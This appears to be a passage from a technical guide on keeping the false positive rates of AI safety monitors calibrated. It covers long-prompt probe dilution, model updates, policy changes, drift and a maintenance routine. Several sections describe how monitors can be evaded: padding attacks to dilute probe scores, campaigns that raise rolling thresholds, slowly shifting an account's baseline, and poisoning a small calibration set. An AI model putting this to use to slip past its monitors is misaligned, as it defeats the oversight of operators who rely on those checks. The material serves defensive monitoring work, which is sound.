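If each product has its own threshold, set to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, the overall rate stays at 0.1% however traffic shifts between products. However, this lowers detection on agents, because their threshold has to be higher, and it requires a separate calibration set for every product.

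### Google's probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied how a new kind of input affects probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on ordinary coding requests and attacks padded with code repositories, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one number, a step called aggregation. The simplest probe averages them. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero, so the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

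An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count more. If each harmful token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request has 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.8% in the long one.

The researchers tried three ways around this dilution:

- **MultiMax** uses the highest token score instead of an average. The probe has several heads, which are scoring rules it learns side by side, and it adds up the highest score from each. Harmless text cannot dilute a maximum, but a very long prompt gives harmless tokens many more chances to produce one high score.
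- **The rolling probe** takes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token therefore matters less than it does in MultiMax.
- **AlphaEvolve**, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, searched through about 2,500 designs. It arrived at variants of MultiMax without having MultiMax as a starting point.

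The table compares these probes with the two older designs and with a prompted classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test data | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign items flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
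| Multi-turn, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| Very long, coding | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful items missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Very long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
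| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that attention probes flag too much on long prompts. An operator who watched only false positives would have thought the attention probe was the best one for long prompts.

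A test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem either, because the attention probe did nearly as well as the rolling probe on them. The plain attention probe was among the best designs on public datasets where the training and test data were similar.

The team also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts, but this training takes far more resources. The rolling probe came close to these error rates without any long training data. AlphaEvolve's result is slightly less impressive than it looks because its search used feedback from some long prompts to choose among designs.

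### What deferral adds and what remained unsolved

A language model handles unfamiliar input better than a probe does, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The probe alone classifies inputs that score below a low threshold or above a high one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. At its best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

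The size of the gain is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers plotted the cascade's results by trying many thresholds on the test data. They also give two figures for the share of prompts that the best cascade defers, about 8% and about 3%.

As in any cascade, an attack never reaches Flash if the probe scores it very low, which can happen when a long prompt dilutes it. A new kind of benign input could also push many more scores into the middle range, which would raise the cost by sending more inputs to Flash.

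No method was best on every kind of data. The rolling probe, which the team selected for further tests, missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The multi-turn false positive rates are very imprecise because the test set apparently contained only 61 benign conversations (every rate is a multiple of 1/61). The rolling probe's 11.5% would then be seven of the 61, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

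An operator can look for such failures before a new use arrives by holding out whole categories of data instead of random items. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied systems that choose which model should answer a request. Choosing the comparison model on the test data, a common evaluation error, distorted the measured rate of harm by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points when they held out whole categories, compared with 0.3 to 3.0 points when they split requests at random.

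### A changed policy

A policy change can immediately change the FPR without changing the flag rate. Suppose searches for software vulnerabilities make up 0.1% of traffic, and the monitor flags 80% of them. These flags are correct while the policy forbids such searches, but they become false positives once the operator allows the searches, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. An FPR of 0.05% would then rise to about 0.13%.

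After relabeling its samples, the operator has to retrain the classifier or correct its verdicts. Moving the threshold instead is a poor fix, because it changes the monitor's behavior on every subject.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) propose a way to correct the classifier's verdicts without retraining it. They add two small probes that read the classifier's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the operator's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right. The probes still need examples labeled under the new policy, which a language model supplied in the tests.

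In one test, Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the three classifiers had no training on that rule. On one dataset, their detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for familiar rules, and the correction reduced the gap to 1.8 points or less.

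Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items that the classifier alone had missed. But the change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from −5.3 to +7.0 percentage points. These datasets contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so the change on real traffic would probably be smaller. An operator aiming for an FPR of 0.05% would still need to measure the change on real traffic before using the method.

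### An old probe on a new model

After the operator replaces the chatbot's model, an activation probe may score the same text differently because it reads the model's internal states, while a classifier that reads only text will score it the same.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and ran the original probes on the updated models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with small add-on weights, did so in 43%. Across all updates, drops this large were most common for probes for private information (57%) and least common for probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest (8%).

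Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the information, but in a slightly different form. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by fitting a map from the new model's states back to the old model's.

However, an update can invalidate the threshold while barely changing the AUROC. If an update adds 2 to every score, harmful prompts still rank above benign ones, but many more benign prompts exceed the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often something like this happens. They set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to a newer version of the model.

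The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, where the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. At another layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts, up from 5%.

In the case where the FPR fell, the update was from one chat version of Mistral to the next. Detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the AUROC again hardly changed. An operator would have received fewer complaints about false positives and might have mistaken this for an improvement. None of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

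For the simplest repair, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and set a new threshold from their scores. This brought the FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases, but it doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair. The operator also has to keep the text of the prompts, because the new threshold can't be computed from the old scores alone. Mapping the new states back to the old ones was less reliable, and one version of the map left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all nine cases.

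The study covers open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The larger changes came mostly from turning a base model into a chat model. Further training of an existing chat model often changed little. An operator that replaces one chat model with another may therefore see the FPR change by less than 15-fold, but it has to measure the FPR to find out.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the text embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads, and the classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. They call the noise tiny, equivalent to turning the embedding by about one degree. But by their formula for Gaussian noise, a setting of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds noise about 60% as long as the embedding, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They also used the noise to simulate a model update instead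 of testing a real one. Their more useful finding is that the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14% even as its performance dropped to chance, so confidence is a poor warning signal.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) presents probes designed to need less repair. They use each internal state's relation to a set of anchor examples instead of its raw coordinates. Even if such a probe keeps its ranking across models, the operator still has to check the threshold.

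### Detectors followed over months

In practice, several of these changes happen at once. No one seems to have published a record of one deployed AI safety monitor's FPR over many months. Anthropic's shadow deployment lasted one month, and the refusal rates Anthropic reports for successive safeguards come from different monitors on different models.

The closest substitute is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have sent each day, based on votes on a website that collected jailbreaks.

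In a study by Piet and colleagues, a detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but missed 5.5% nine months later. They report no matching rise in false positives, but the dataset is too small to rule one out. With about 2,000 benign prompts a month, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about two false flags a month, so even a doubling could be due to chance.

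Weekly retraining largely prevented the decline. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with it. Retraining worked just as well with labels produced by the detector itself as with the true labels.

Network security has longer records of how legitimate use changes. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies household devices from their network traffic, week by week through 2022 and 2023. Its performance declined as the devices' legitimate behavior changed, with no attacker involved. The decline was uneven, and recall on at least one device later recovered, so a yearly test could easily have missed the dip.

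### Fixed, recalibrated and rolling thresholds

A fixed threshold makes results comparable over time. If the flag rate doubles and nobody has changed the monitor or the model, the traffic must have changed. But a fixed threshold doesn't keep the FPR on target.

In periodic recalibration, the operator collects a new benign sample every few months, or after a known change, and uses it to set a new threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests this on a related problem, where a threshold determines when a language model is confident enough to answer. A new prompt template that asked the model to reason raised the error rate to 20.3%, above the 10% limit, and a new threshold set with a few hundred labeled examples reduced it to 6.7%. A more formal template barely changed the error rate, so not every prompt edit requires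 a new threshold.

A rolling quantile automates recalibration. The monitor might always flag the highest-scoring 0.1% of the past 30 days' traffic. This needs no labels and adapts to new products, but it keeps the flag rate constant rather than the false positive rate.

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeable data, and changing traffic breaks that assumption. Bista and colleagues do not claim that its guarantee holds under arbitrary shifts. Researchers have extended the method in two ways.

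Reweighting the calibration items can correct for a change in the traffic mix. If agents grow from 5% to 30% of traffic, each agent item in the old calibration set should count six times as much, and every other item about 0.74 times as much. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) computes weights from how closely old prompts resemble new ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group an item belongs to. In its test on detecting false statements by language models, the ordinary method was close to its target on average but varied more across mixes than the adaptive method.

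Weights cannot help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new traffic, for example if users start sending million-token prompts and the set has none. Weights also fail if the same input now produces a different score. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes such a case in groups of AI agents. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, a method that should have included the correct answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time, although the question had not changed. A monitor that reads other agents' opinions might have a similar weakness.

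The other extension, adaptive conformal inference, corrects the threshold after each result. For a monitor, the rule after each benign item would be

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (F − α),

where F is 1 if the monitor flagged the item and 0 if it didn't, α is the target FPR, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a target of 0.1%, one false flag raises the threshold as much as 999 correctly passed items lower it.

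*Green SARC* (2026) tested this kind of rule on predicted upper limits for the resources an AI task will use. Limits set on short conversations held for 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system would have rejected work needlessly. The adaptive rule brought the figure to 90.0%. But that system measures every task's actual resource use soon afterwards, whereas a monitor's operator doesn't find out whether an item was benign unless someone reads it. If the operator treats every item as benign to avoid reading them, the rule behaves like a rolling quantile.

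### How misuse enters the baseline

Attacks in unlabeled calibration data raise a monitor's threshold, and a threshold set at a rolling quantile is continually recalibrated on new unlabeled data. Suppose a service always flags the top-scoring 0.1% of its traffic, about 10,000 exchanges a day, and a campaign adds 20,000 high-scoring harmful exchanges a day. A fixed threshold would flag nearly all of the campaign, but the rolling threshold soon rises enough to miss at least half of it. The flag rate stays level and precision rises to nearly 100%, because the attacks have displaced the usual false positives, so both metrics look good despite the missed attacks.

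Shire and Kim measured a similar effect. After a model update, they set each probe's new threshold by rank matching, so that it flagged the same share of unlabeled traffic as before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% when thresholds were set on benign prompts alone.

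An abuser can also shift the baseline slowly. Suppose a monitor compares each account with its own recent history and flags any account whose weekly number of chemistry questions rises by more than 20%. An account that asks 5% more questions each week never triggers the rule, but after a year it sends more than 12 times as many as at the start. Comparing the account with itself a year earlier, or with similar accounts, would reveal the change.

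Stored benign data need protection too. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored benign prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest, then reset the threshold to flag 1% of the set. The ten harmful prompts made up that entire 1%, and the probes then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Someone who can add a few items to a small calibration set can therefore disable the monitor. Reviewers could cause the same failure by accidentally labeling a few attacks as benign.

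Retraining on a monitor's own verdicts has a similar weakness, since every attack the monitor misses becomes a benign training example. Piet and colleagues avoided serious damage because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. To guard against sudden changes, they built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. When a prompt leads to a harmful answer, this detector replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It missed more familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did, but found some unfamiliar ones that the retrained detector had missed.

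### A routine for checking a monitor

1. **Rescore stored prompts after every technical change.** The operator keeps one set of benign prompts and one of harmful prompts, and runs both through the system before it launches a new model, system prompt or monitor. In the tests by Shire and Kim, counting flags on stored benign prompts identified 94% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved. It also raised a false alarm in 11% of the other cases. A check of AUROC identified only 2%. The harmful set is necessary because, as Chen and colleagues note, controlling false positives does not by itself limit how much harm a monitor misses.

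2. **Track flag rates by segment every week.** The segments can be the same products, languages, lengths and professions as in the benign sample. A segment with 200,000 exchanges and a flag rate of 0.05% has about 100 flags a week, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 80 and 120. With 100 segments, those limits would give about five false warnings a week. Limits of 70 and 130 would give about one a month. Flags from one user tend to come together, so the operator should also count flagged users.

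3. **Label a random sample of flags.** This separates a rise in false positives from a rise in misuse. Suppose the flag rate in a segment doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, and precision was 10% before. If precision is now 5%, the FPR has roughly doubled and the rate of correct flags is unchanged. If precision is now 55%, the FPR is unchanged and the monitor is catching 11 times as much misuse.

4. **Label some unflagged traffic.** Sandoval and Topcu point out that the flag rate cannot reveal harmful items that the monitor passes. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged items and find nothing harmful, the missed share is probably below 0.1%. That is far too coarse to measure misuse at 1 in 100,000, but it would reveal a large campaign. Reviewers can find more by reading items just below the threshold, items that a different kind of monitor flagged, and conversations that users reported.

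Automatic drift alarms can supplement the labels, but they may go off late. Sandoval and Topcu tested an alarm based on their two probes by gradually adding a new category of harm to the traffic. The alarm detected all ten categories they tried, but only after the new category had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category would already have arrived.

The operator should decide in advance what will trigger recalibration, so that nobody moves the threshold simply because complaints have increased. Reasonable triggers are:

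- a new underlying model or a major change to the system prompt, before launch;
- a new product or type of input that passes 1% of traffic;
- a segment whose audited FPR is more than twice its target, after allowing for sampling error;
- a policy change, once reviewers have relabeled the samples;
- three months without any of these.

A rise in both flags and precision should not be on the list, because it means more misuse, and a higher threshold would let more of it through. The operator should also test each new threshold on the stored attacks before using it. Sandoval and Topcu use a similar rule in their maintenance process, which accepts an update only if detection and false positives both stay within set limits on data not used for the update. With a limited number of labels, they found a repair that passed for 79 of 100 simulated changes in traffic, and the rest required retraining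 the classifier itself.
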